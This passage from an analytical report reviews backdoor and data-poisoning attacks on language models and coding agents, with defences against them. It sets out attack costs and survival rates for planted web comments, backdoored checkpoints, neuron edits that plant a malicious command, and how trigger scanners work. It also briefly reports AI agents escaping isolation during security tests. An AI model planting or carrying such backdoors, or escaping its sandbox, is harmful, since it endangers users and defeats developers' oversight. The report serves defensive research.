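The result is about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives it as 0.15%. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of the crawl would be more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the 0.13% is a share of all crawled pages, while Wikipedia's share is of the documents that developers kept. It also depends on an attacker trying every page in the crawl.

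Whether a page passes the filters seems to depend much more on the rest of the page than on the comment. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than the 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had survived, but this didn't significantly improve survival. All of these comments were fluent English, though, and a long run of random characters, like those in the gibberish experiments, might well lower a page's score.

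Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues tested this step separately, using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase pages that contained the four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' study. Claims that one brand is better survived in 65.3% of pages. Answers to harmful requests survived in 70%, but the trigger next to them survived in only 6.7%. Gibberish survived in 1.2%. Where developers rewrite their data, planting a belief looks much easier than planting a backdoor with a rare trigger.

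Advertisements failed as a route into Common Crawl, although buying them would be a simple way to put text on thousands of sites, often without the sites' owners seeing it in advance. Graf and colleagues found no text ads in more than a million ad slots from the crawl. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because an ad usually loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them. About 6% contained readable text, but none of it was written by an advertiser. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the ads appeared, but in separate frames whose contents aren't part of the page's text.

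### From an inclusion rate to a number of pages

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who wants *n* poisoned documents in the corpus needs about *n*/*p* attempts. For 250 documents, this gives

250 / 0.001345 ≈ 186,000 pages

Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts, which they consider within reach of automated commenting. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. The attacker would post on about 3.4% of the pages, or 6,300.

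The calculation counts every page with comments as open to the attacker. In a larger sample of 372,883 such pages, only 84,429 (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. An attacker who used only those pages would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough, assuming those pages survive the filters as often as the others.

It also assumes that the comments stay up. Graf and colleagues posted comments only on their own test sites, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites or their users. The test sites ran WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings. Real sites often add spam filters and moderators. If these removed nine in ten comments before the crawler visited, every figure above would be ten times as large.

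The sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already collected, so the estimate does not account for the chance that the crawler fails to return after the attacker posts. Commercial developers also run their own crawlers and filters, which may behave quite differently from the public ones.

The weakest part of this reasoning is probably the figure of 250, which comes from experiments with much longer documents. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or roughly 50 tokens, so 250 of them would total about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the original experiments. Nobody has shown that so little text is enough to insert a backdoor.

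An attacker with a more ambitious goal needs many more pages. Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main experiments with the command backdoor. To get that many into a corpus through comments, an attacker would have to try about 370 million pages and post on 12.6 million of them. Even planting a brand preference looks difficult at the rates Graf and colleagues tested. Their lowest rate, 0.001% of tokens, amounts to about 10,000 comments in the corpus of their largest model, and they estimate that an attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to place them.

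The study is therefore good evidence that ordinary filtering doesn't keep strangers' comments out of a training corpus, a question earlier work had left open, but much weaker evidence that a spammer could plant a useful backdoor in a commercial model.

### People who can reach finetuning data

Souly and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the feasibility of attacks on finetuning data was less well studied than that of attacks on web data. This still seems to be true of measurements. No known study has done the kind of multiplication for any finetuning route that Graf and colleagues did for comments.

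To estimate the access of an attacker who poses as a contractor writing example answers, researchers would need to multiply the chance that a company hires the attacker, the share of the attacker's examples that pass review, and the share of those that end up in the final dataset. Companies rarely publish any of these numbers.

The review step is very important because the attacks in the finetuning experiments needed only about 30 to 1,000 poisoned examples. A contractor who writes 20 examples a day would produce 30 in two days and 1,000 in ten working weeks, so one person could supply enough if nobody noticed. An attacker who posts web comments can make up for a low survival rate by posting more, but a contractor whose poisoned examples keep failing review is more likely to lose the job.

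Public datasets are open to more people, but they don't always give an attacker control of the whole example. If a developer takes only the prompts and has other models write the answers, as the Olmo 3 team often did, an attacker could plant a trigger, but the answer to it might be harmless. An attacker who uploads complete conversations, or pairs of preferred and rejected answers, controls both the prompts and the answers if developers use them unchanged.

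An attacker can also poison agent traces without joining anyone's project. *Malice in Agentland* showed this by hiding instructions in web pages and tool output. This poison enters training much later than a planted comment would. No one has measured how often developers' agents visit pages that strangers can edit, or how often developers keep traces in which an agent did something odd.

Companies such as OpenAI offer finetuning services that train a private copy of a model on the examples a customer uploads, so customers who poison their own data endanger only users of their own products. An outsider can insert a backdoor through such a service when an honest customer uploads examples that came from someone else.

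Insiders have the most direct access. Bowers and colleagues assumed an inside attacker in their experiments on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which is reasonable because few outsiders could edit that training data. But how often an employee would attempt such an attack, and whether coworkers would notice, depend on a company's security practices, which a training experiment can't measure.

### Backdoored checkpoints and edited weights

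An attacker who publishes a whole model doesn't need access to anyone else's training data. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, covers both poisoned checkpoints and poisoned datasets as ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three of the researchers also worked on a detailed study of poisoned checkpoints.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who finetunes an open model, advertises it as a better coding agent, and uploads it to a public model hub. The attacker controls the data and the training method but has no control after publication, including over who downloads the model or which agent software they run it with.

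The attacker can still learn a lot about that software in advance. Someone who runs a coding agent on their own model can read everything the agent sends to the model, even if the agent's code is secret. Syros and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to train some backdoors that work in several agents and others that work in only one.

In tests of two open models in three coding agents, the highest attack success rate was 96.2%. Planting the backdoor by supervised finetuning made the models worse at programming, but a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks recovered most or all of the loss and left the backdoor in place. Some of the resulting backdoored models beat the clean originals on standard benchmarks, which would give a developer comparing scores a reason to choose them.

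Poisoning a coding agent takes more work than poisoning a chatbot. In these experiments, the backdoor barely worked unless the training examples also included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Someone reading the model's reasoning during an attack might therefore notice something strange, but people tend to use coding agents so that they don't have to watch every step.

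An attacker can also insert a backdoor without training the model. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) changed fewer than ten neurons in a finished model. A neuron here is a small unit that responds to some pattern in the text and makes certain tokens more or less likely. They chose neurons that are almost inactive in normal use and rewrote each one so that it responds to the trigger and makes one token of a malicious command more likely.

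Editing seven neurons was enough to backdoor an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work. With 23 examples to fit the edit, the model produced the command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to backdoor. It produced the command in 51% of tests with the trigger when the edit was fitted to 23 examples, and in 83.7% with about 2,400. The edit also depended on the format that the agent software expects. In a format it hadn't seen, one edited model produced exactly the right action only 40% of the time.

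Each edited neuron supplies about one token, so the method suits only short outputs, such as the download command in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

Editing a model requires write access to its weights but no access to the training data or training run. People who upload models to a hub have write access, as do some employees of any company that trains models. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that an intruder could also get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. A developer could check every training example and still deploy a model that someone altered after training.

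Making a poisoned model is cheap. In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the software company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model for under $100 in about an hour, according to *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. This is consistent with the finetuning experiments, which also used little compute. Her result provides little information about the harder part of the attack, which is getting people to use the model.

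There is some reason to think that people would trust a model from an unfamiliar source. Zeng and colleagues point out that people often run models at home that a third party has compressed, finetuned or merged. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the open model GPT-J-6B so that it gave one false answer, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard benchmarks, so its scores didn't reveal the change. Mithril Security didn't measure how many people would trust a model from an unfamiliar source, and neither did any experiment described here.

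To activate a backdoor with a rare string as its trigger, the attacker must also get that string in front of the victim's agent. Triggers that occur in ordinary use avoid this problem, such as the file paths in Hu and colleagues' study or the date that Zeng and colleagues use as one example. The attacker can wait for them to appear, but gives up some control over when the attack happens and whom it affects.

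### Incidents outside the laboratory

None of these studies reports a confirmed case of a real attacker planting a learned backdoor in a deployed language model. Carlini and colleagues, who are among the few to have looked for a real attack on any web-scale dataset, knew of none. They searched two image collections for domains that had changed owners since the collection's release and now served different images. In the smaller collection, they found one such domain, owned by a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In the larger one, LAION-400M, about 180 million images had changed, but they found no domain with signs of an attack.

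For the more recent method of editing neurons, Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use it.

Criminals do attack the software around models. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026, two releases of Microsoft's agent framework on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, contained a program that stole login credentials for Azure and GitHub. "Poisoned" in the headline refers to this program, which ran whenever Python started, with or without a trigger in a prompt. The attack did not involve training a model.

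Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction for model files. A file can contain malicious code that runs on the user's computer, and ordinary malware scanners are the first defence against it. A backdoor in the weights contains no such code. Reports of "malicious models" on public hubs can refer to either, so counting them gives only weak evidence of how common backdoors are.

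Model hubs themselves may also be vulnerable. Zeng and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during internal security tests and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They don't say that anyone altered a hosted model, but the incident suggests that an attacker might be able to reach a trusted publisher's weights instead of building a reputation under a new name.

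Activists have openly tried to spoil training data. Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, lets artists alter their pictures so that an image generator trained on them learns the wrong associations. Nepenthes, a 2025 program, traps crawlers in an endless series of nonsense pages. A campaign called Poison Fountain, which became public in January 2026, asks website owners to feed crawlers subtly faulty material. These efforts show that people are willing to poison web data, some of them without pay. But they are meant to make models worse in general or to keep crawlers away. They don't tie a trigger to a target behaviour, so even a successful campaign wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor.

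The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attackers rarely use backdoors, because a good backdoor is hard to find and few people have searched for one. Still, if many criminals were using backdoored models to steal credentials, some victims would probably have traced the theft to the model by now. The experiments suggest that a backdoored checkpoint is cheap to make, so a more likely explanation for the lack of cases is that thieves don't yet need one. Someone who can slip a credential stealer into a popular software package gets the same credentials at once, without training a model or waiting for a trigger. Thieves would have more reason to use backdoors if ordinary software became better protected, or if agents gained access that other programs don't have.

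### The two threat models compared

The measurements don't show which stage is more exposed. Almost anyone can try to add text to pretraining data, but success depends on chance and the rate is low. An attacker has much more control over finetuning data, though there is hardly any evidence on how often an outsider could gain that control.

The number of models at risk is just as hard to compare. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, so a single comment could enter the training data of many unrelated models. But each model would have to learn the backdoor separately, and some might not. A backdoored checkpoint already contains the backdoor, and as *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out, compromising one widely used model can affect many users.

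The table separates finetuning attacks that supply data from those that supply a finished model, because the attacker's position differs so much between the two. Direct edits to the weights count as supplying a finished model.

| | Poisoned web text in pretraining | Poisoned data in finetuning | Backdoored checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can publish or comment online | A contractor, dataset contributor or insider; for agent traces, anyone who can publish online | An uploader to a model hub, or an insider or intruder who can change stored weights |
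| Access | Indirect; Graf and colleagues estimate a 0.13% chance per page tried | Direct if the examples pass review; no published estimate | Complete until release; the attacker then needs people to use the model |
| Knowledge of later training | Almost none, except for open projects | Usually little; more for an insider | Little, but many users run the model with no further training |
| Control over the result | Low, since the attacker can't test the model or correct the poison; Hu and colleagues still reached about 92% in their best setting | Moderate; the attacker writes the examples but doesn't choose the training method | High; the attacker can test the model before release, and Syros and colleagues reached 96.2% |
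| Delay before effect | Months at least, for crawling, pretraining and post-training | Until the developer's next finetuning run and release | Possibly hours, once someone runs the model and the trigger appears |
| Downstream models affected | Potentially every model trained on the same crawl, if each learns the backdoor | Every model finetuned on the dataset, if each learns the backdoor | The checkpoint itself, and models built on it if the backdoor survives their training |

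## Tests of defences at each stage

Researchers have tested most backdoor defences on models they poisoned by finetuning, for the same reasons of cost and convenience that shaped research on attacks. A defender can filter the training data, inspect or retrain the finished model, or restrict what the deployed system can do. Restrictions on a deployed system work the same way whether the backdoor came from pretraining or finetuning, but filtering, inspection and retraining may work differently for each.

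### Filters on pretraining data

Removing a poisoned document before pretraining takes almost no effort, while removing its effect afterwards can take a great deal. But the filters that developers already use offer weak protection because they are designed to remove spam and junk. In tests by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicate documents did not change how many planted comments survived. A tool that compares whole documents keeps two different pages even if they contain the same comment. Comparing shorter passages would catch a comment pasted word for word on many pages, but not one that a language model reworded each time.

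Quality filters should work better against incoherent poison, such as the texts in *Winter Soldier*, than against fluent comments.

A developer could also filter for a known kind of poison. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts, so they would be easy to find, because few ordinary web pages contain chat-template markers. However, Hu and colleagues point out that their own rule-stating documents have no template to filter on. Those documents also produced the stronger backdoor, so a filter for chat markers would miss the more effective poison.

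Rewriting web text with a language model looks more promising, at least against artificial triggers and outputs. In Graf and colleagues' test, paraphrasing removed nearly all the gibberish, and the repeated text that teaches a model to leak its prompt survived in only 1% of documents. Most of the planted brand claims remained, although only about a third of the documents still had the claim in question-and-answer form.

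Graf and colleagues measured which text survives rewriting, but did not train a model on the rewritten documents. They also didn't test whether stated rules, such as those in Hu and colleagues' documents, survive. A rule linking a file path to a command is closer to a factual claim than to gibberish, and a faithful paraphrase would keep it. Rewriting might therefore do little against the most effective pretraining backdoor so far.

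Even a very good filter has to cope with the size of the corpus. If 250 poisoned documents are enough for a backdoor and a filter removes a share *d* of them, the number that the attacker must get past all the other obstacles is

250 / (1 − *d*)

With *d* = 99%, this comes to 25,000. An attacker who posts comments would then have to try about 18.6 million pages and post on 630,000 of them, compared with 186,000 and 6,300 without the filter. The filter makes the attack 100 times as laborious, but not impossible.

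With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter will also flag a million clean documents in a corpus of a billion. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach it, about 98% of the documents it flags will be clean. One person checking a flagged document every minute would need more than eight working years, so human review is impractical. The developer could instead discard everything flagged and lose only 0.1% of the corpus. This is probably worth doing, unless the false alarms are concentrated in something valuable, such as technical documentation.

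The 99% figure is also an average over different kinds of poison, and an attacker who can run the filter privately needs only one kind that usually passes. Developers of open models publish their filters, which makes this easier, although Graf and colleagues had little success when they tried to improve comments in this way.

With records of provenance (where each piece of text came from), defenders don't need to recognise poison by its content. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, treating comments separately from the main text of a page, giving less weight to pages where strangers can post without an account, and comparing crawls of the same page to spot new comments. Removing all comments would prevent poisoning through comments, but it would also remove useful discussions, and an attacker could still publish whole pages.

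Cryptographic hashes can protect datasets made of links, but not against a page that was already poisoned when the crawler first copied it.

### Finetuning datasets small enough to read

A company that finetunes a model on 10,000 examples can have someone read all of them. At one example a minute, this takes about 170 hours, or a month of full-time work. The large datasets that model developers use are too big to check this way. Olmo 3's supervised finetuning set has 2.27 million examples, which would take one person about 19 years to read at the same pace.

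A reviewer can read every example and still miss a backdoor, because a backdoor is a pattern across examples. Suppose 100 examples in a coding dataset mention the same software library, and each answer uses an outdated function with a known security flaw. A reviewer who sees one of them may take it for an ordinary mistake. The evidence of poisoning is that the mistake appears whenever the library does, which a reviewer can see only by comparing examples.

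Software could make such comparisons by checking whether answers differ systematically when a particular phrase is present. But a dataset contains so many phrases that some will be linked to unusual answers by chance. The check would also miss triggers with no fixed wording, such as a topic or a style.

Comparing the suspicious examples with one another may not be enough either. In the homeopathic learning experiments, the poisoned examples produced a backdoor only after they were mixed with similar clean ones. A developer therefore needs to test the model trained on the final mixture, as well as each separate dataset in it.

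### Microsoft's scanner for hidden triggers

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data at all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes a scanner, built by a team at Microsoft, that needs only the model's files. It searches for the trigger in four steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model with only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat template, and the model continues from there. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Poisoned models often respond by reproducing examples from the data used to poison them, including the trigger.
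2. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar outputs, and looks for strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group.
3. It cuts the strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens. It then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model's processing changes.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious candidates on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes the output enough.

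The third step relies on three signals. The first involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. In a poisoned model, the tokens of the trigger attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. A trigger also makes the output more predictable, which lowers its entropy, and makes the model's normal answer less likely. For backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner combines these as

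score = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × likelihood of the normal answer

The attention term is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, and the likelihood is on a logarithmic scale. The entropy term also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. Candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The Microsoft team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which the team had poisoned itself. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that repeated a fixed hostile phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In the five fixed-phrase models it missed, it either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger outside the top ten.

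The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of clearing all 13. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms on a model hub with 10,000 clean models.

The scanner can be used without knowing the exact target behaviour, but the tests did use some knowledge of the kind of behaviour involved. For insecure code, the team changed the weights in the formula and used a program that finds security flaws to decide whether a candidate worked. Someone scanning for an unknown behaviour would have to choose the weights and the method of checking candidates without that knowledge.

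An approximate trigger is often enough to reveal a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful answers. But the Microsoft team notes that an attacker could make the backdoor harder to find by training it to activate only on the exact trigger.

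Triggers without fixed wording are a bigger problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's basic assumption, that a model leaks its trigger, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Of 512 short texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The full scanner was not tested, but its later steps can't find a trigger that never appears in the leaked text.

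Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers based on meaning, assuming that the defender already knew the target behaviour. They looked inside the model for the circumstances that produce that behaviour. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Microsoft adds that the scanner can miss triggers inserted to identify a model's owner and can't examine models available only through an online service. The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

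### Removing a backdoor without knowing the trigger

A defender could try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, most simply by training the model further on clean data. In earlier experiments, the results ranged from near-complete removal to almost none. The training method is one reason for the variation. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, report that LoRA, which trains only a small adapter, is notably ineffective at removing backdoors, partly because it changes the model too weakly. A company that adapts a downloaded model with LoRA therefore shouldn't assume that this training has removed any backdoor.

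Clean training can also do more harm than good. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested it on models that process both images and text. On one image-captioning task, five of six backdoors still had an attack success rate (ASR) above 83% afterwards. On a question-answering task with another model, clean training almost eliminated one backdoor but cut the model's score on ordinary questions from 84 to 9.

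In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defender can remove an unknown backdoor by inserting a second one with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger. Inserting the second backdoor may overwrite the first, and unlearning the second may teach the model to ignore triggers more generally.

Huang and colleagues ran 115 such experiments on agents built from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They used triggers such as the user's location or language, and target behaviours such as deleting files or transferring money. Inserting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other models the original backdoor survived wholly or partly, and in others the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action. The researchers then trained the models to ignore the new trigger,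 which brought the original backdoor's ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

Attackers can make this defence less effective by inserting several backdoors at once. When a model contained two to four, adding the defensive backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Unlearning the defensive backdoor then brought the original backdoors' success rates below 5% in 19 of 21 tests. Even after successful removal, one model's intermediate layers showed traces of the original trigger.

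Removing a backdoor may be harder in practice than it was in these experiments. Huang and colleagues trained their poisoned agents to announce that they had detected a trigger before acting on it, with the same announcement for all triggers of the same type. This helped them measure whether an agent recognised a trigger, but it also gave different backdoors a common component. An original backdoor never fully survived when the defensive one had a trigger of the same type, which Huang and colleagues link to the shared announcement. A real attacker would have no reason to include such an announcement. All the backdoors also came from finetuning a single model.

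*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026), a November 2026 article on the Russian site SecurityLab, reports on three other ways to disable backdoors. One removes suspicious changes from a LoRA adapter. Another steers malicious behaviour into a separate block of the model during finetuning, and the developer then switches that block off. In most tests across four model families, this lowered the ASR from 100% to between 0% and 10%.

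*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) describes the most general of the three defences, which requires neither a clean copy of the model nor any knowledge of the trigger. Li and Kim make several copies of the suspect model, train each with a different artificial backdoor, and compare each with a clean counterpart. Changes that recur across the copies form a "backdoor signature". They then suppress the matching parts of the suspect model and finetune it briefly to restore its fluency. They found that the link between a trigger and its behaviour is stored redundantly across many layers, which would explain why removing a few components often isn't enough to remove a backdoor.

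The signature comes from backdoors that Li and Kim added to an existing model, so their method should work best on backdoors that change the model in a similar way. A backdoor formed gradually during pretraining might change the model differently.

Methods that clean adapters are even more closely tied to finetuning. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) found that removing a single direction from each adapter module reduced the ASR to 0% in models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. This worked because the backdoor lay entirely within the adapter. According to the paper, a backdoor suppressed this way can return after brief retraining, so a low ASR immediately after cleaning is not enough to show that the backdoor is gone. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares the adapted model with a trusted base model to find unusual changes in how the adapted model represents requests it should refuse. If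 the base model is poisoned, the method has no trustworthy reference for this comparison.

### Whether the same methods work on pretrained backdoors

The table shows which backdoors researchers used to test the main defences.

| Defence | Source | Backdoors tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting web text | Graf and colleagues | Poisoned documents, without training a model | Removed about 99% of gibberish but kept 65% of planted claims |
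| Scanning for triggers | *The Trigger in the Haystack* | Finetuned | Detected 41 of 47 |
| Inserting and unlearning a second backdoor | Huang and colleagues | Finetuned | Original ASR below 5% in 35 of 40 runs |
| Removing a direction from an adapter | *Suppression Is Not Erasure* | Finetuned | ASR of 0% at first, but the backdoor can return |
| Unlearning one known trigger to remove others | Bouger and colleagues, described below | Pretrained, and added by continued pretraining | Worked for some pairs of backdoors |

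The Microsoft scanner seems unlikely to find a backdoor from poisoned web text. Half of the examples used to poison its test models contained the trigger, and the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and task. These rates are of the same order as the poisoned share of the data. If a pretrained model also reproduced its training data roughly in proportion, a poisoning rate of 0.1% would produce about one poisoned output in every two scans of 510 outputs. At the rate of 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' largest models, producing one would take over 1,000 scans.

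This is only a rough estimate, because a model may memorise unusual text more strongly than ordinary text. But another problem is that the scanner's prompts consist of chat markers, which make the model more likely to reproduce conversations from post-training than web pages. Prompts that resemble web pages might work better, although nobody appears to have tried them.

The attention signal might not carry over either. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words in sequence make these models switch from English to French or German.

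Lasnier and colleagues identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) most involved in responding to each trigger. They copied the activity of one head at a time from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, and measured how much more likely the foreign text became. They used a similar method to find the ten heads that matter most for the output language in ordinary text. Three to six heads appeared in both sets of ten, far more than expected by chance. The backdoor therefore partly reuses the model's normal machinery for choosing a language, so a detector that looks for unusual activity could miss it.

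However, any backdoor that switches languages might use the attention heads that control language, including one added by finetuning. Lasnier and colleagues didn't compare backdoors added in pretraining with those added in finetuning. The Microsoft team also found a weaker attention signal when the backdoor produced insecure code than when it produced a fixed phrase, so the target behaviour may matter more than the training stage.

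Finding the parts of a model that respond to a trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, on the Gaperon models. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other text almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from switching languages. Features in the main stream of information between layers gave much better control over the French backdoor. The researchers already knew the triggers, so their experiments help explain the backdoors but don't provide a way to find unknown ones.

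Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of removal in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They used six models, each with up to eight backdoors. The language-switching backdoors in the Gaperon models came from pretraining, and the researchers added the other backdoors by continued pretraining. They then trained each model to ignore one trigger, using ordinary text in which the trigger had no effect.

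Unlearning one backdoor often weakened others too. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language switch removed the other. Unlearning a backdoor that the researchers had added later, which forced lowercase text, also weakened the two language switches from pretraining. Training on the same kind of clean text without any triggers had no such effect, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the result.

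Backdoors that made a model produce one fixed sentence were much more resistant, and usually kept an ASR near 100% when the researchers removed other kinds of backdoor. This exception is worrying because the agents in Hu and colleagues' study also learned to produce a fixed string. Every trigger in these tests was also a sequence of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore strings of that kind. The method might not affect a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary file path.

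Bouger and colleagues found that unlearning one backdoor tended to remove another when both removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. This similarity helps explain the results, but a defender can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because measuring it requires knowing how successfully removing that backdoor would change the model's activity.

More models with known pretraining backdoors would help researchers test removal. The developers of Apertus, another open model family, included 50 conversations with a trigger in their pretraining corpus, each repeated twice. In early tests, Antoun and colleagues found that the released models didn't respond reliably to the trigger, possibly because there were so few examples. The models are therefore of little use for testing removal. The result is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that 100 poisoned documents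 were too few to insert a backdoor.

### Restrictions on deployed agents

Restricting an agent's permissions can limit the damage from an undetected backdoor. Hu and colleagues' backdoor downloads a script and runs it, and an agent can't do this without access to unknown websites. A company could also require a person's approval before an agent transfers money, deletes files or sends data outside the company. These measures apply to the agent's actions, so they don't depend on the trigger or on when the backdoor entered the model.

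Checking inputs for triggers is less reliable because, as Hu and colleagues point out, an ordinary-looking trigger can be part of a legitimate request and so may pass the check. Restricting permissions has limits too, since an agent that needs to send emails can leak information by email, and a coding assistant can write insecure code without doing anything forbidden. People who approve many harmless actions may also stop reading the requests carefully.

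### The cost of recovery

Recovery is easiest when the poison entered during finetuning and the developer still has the clean model from before finetuning. The developer can remove the suspicious data and repeat the finetuning, which took ten minutes on one chip in the earlier case with 10,000 examples. A large developer would need longer to repeat all of post-training, but still much less time than to start again. For the larger Olmo 3 model, repeating post-training would take about nine days, compared with 56 for the whole training process.

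A developer whose model was backdoored during pretraining rarely has a clean checkpoint to return to. If 250 poisoned documents are randomly distributed in a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the first appears on average after only about 1 billion tokens. Returning to a checkpoint from before then would mean repeating more than 99% of pretraining. Graf and colleagues note that fixing a poisoned corpus may require retraining from scratch. Retraining works only if the developer can find the poisoned documents, because the same corpus could produce the same backdoor again.

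Patching the model would take far less compute. Bouger and colleagues removed a known trigger in 20 training steps, using about 84 million tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations by the usual rule of thumb, or roughly three hours on the same chip. But the developer must either know the trigger or hope that unlearning a different one will also remove the backdoor, and must then check that later training doesn't restore it.

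Retraining or patching the base model doesn't repair the copies that other people have already downloaded. Each company that finetuned the old model would have to patch its own version or repeat its finetuning on the new one. Developers may be able to calculate the weight change that repairs the base model and add it to the derived models, as Nutter and colleagues did with planted beliefs. Their experiments didn't test whether this removes backdoors, and the change might interfere with what each derived model learned in finetuning.

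Model developers can prepare by recording which documents went into each training run and keeping checkpoints from every stage. They can also plant harmless backdoors during pretraining, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, to measure how well their filters, scanners and removal methods work. Bouger and colleagues suggest unlearning these backdoors later, in the hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. Developers should repeat their tests after supervised finetuning, since Hu and colleagues' backdoor was much harder to see in the base model.

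A company that downloads a model has fewer options. It can compare the file's hash with one from the publisher, which would reveal changes made after release but not poisoning during the original training. It can scan the file for ordinary malware and the weights for backdoors, but a clean scan is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on poisoned web text. If the developer has published the training data, the company can search it once someone reports a suspicious trigger. Most developers don't publish their data, so the company's most dependable protection is to limit what the model can do.
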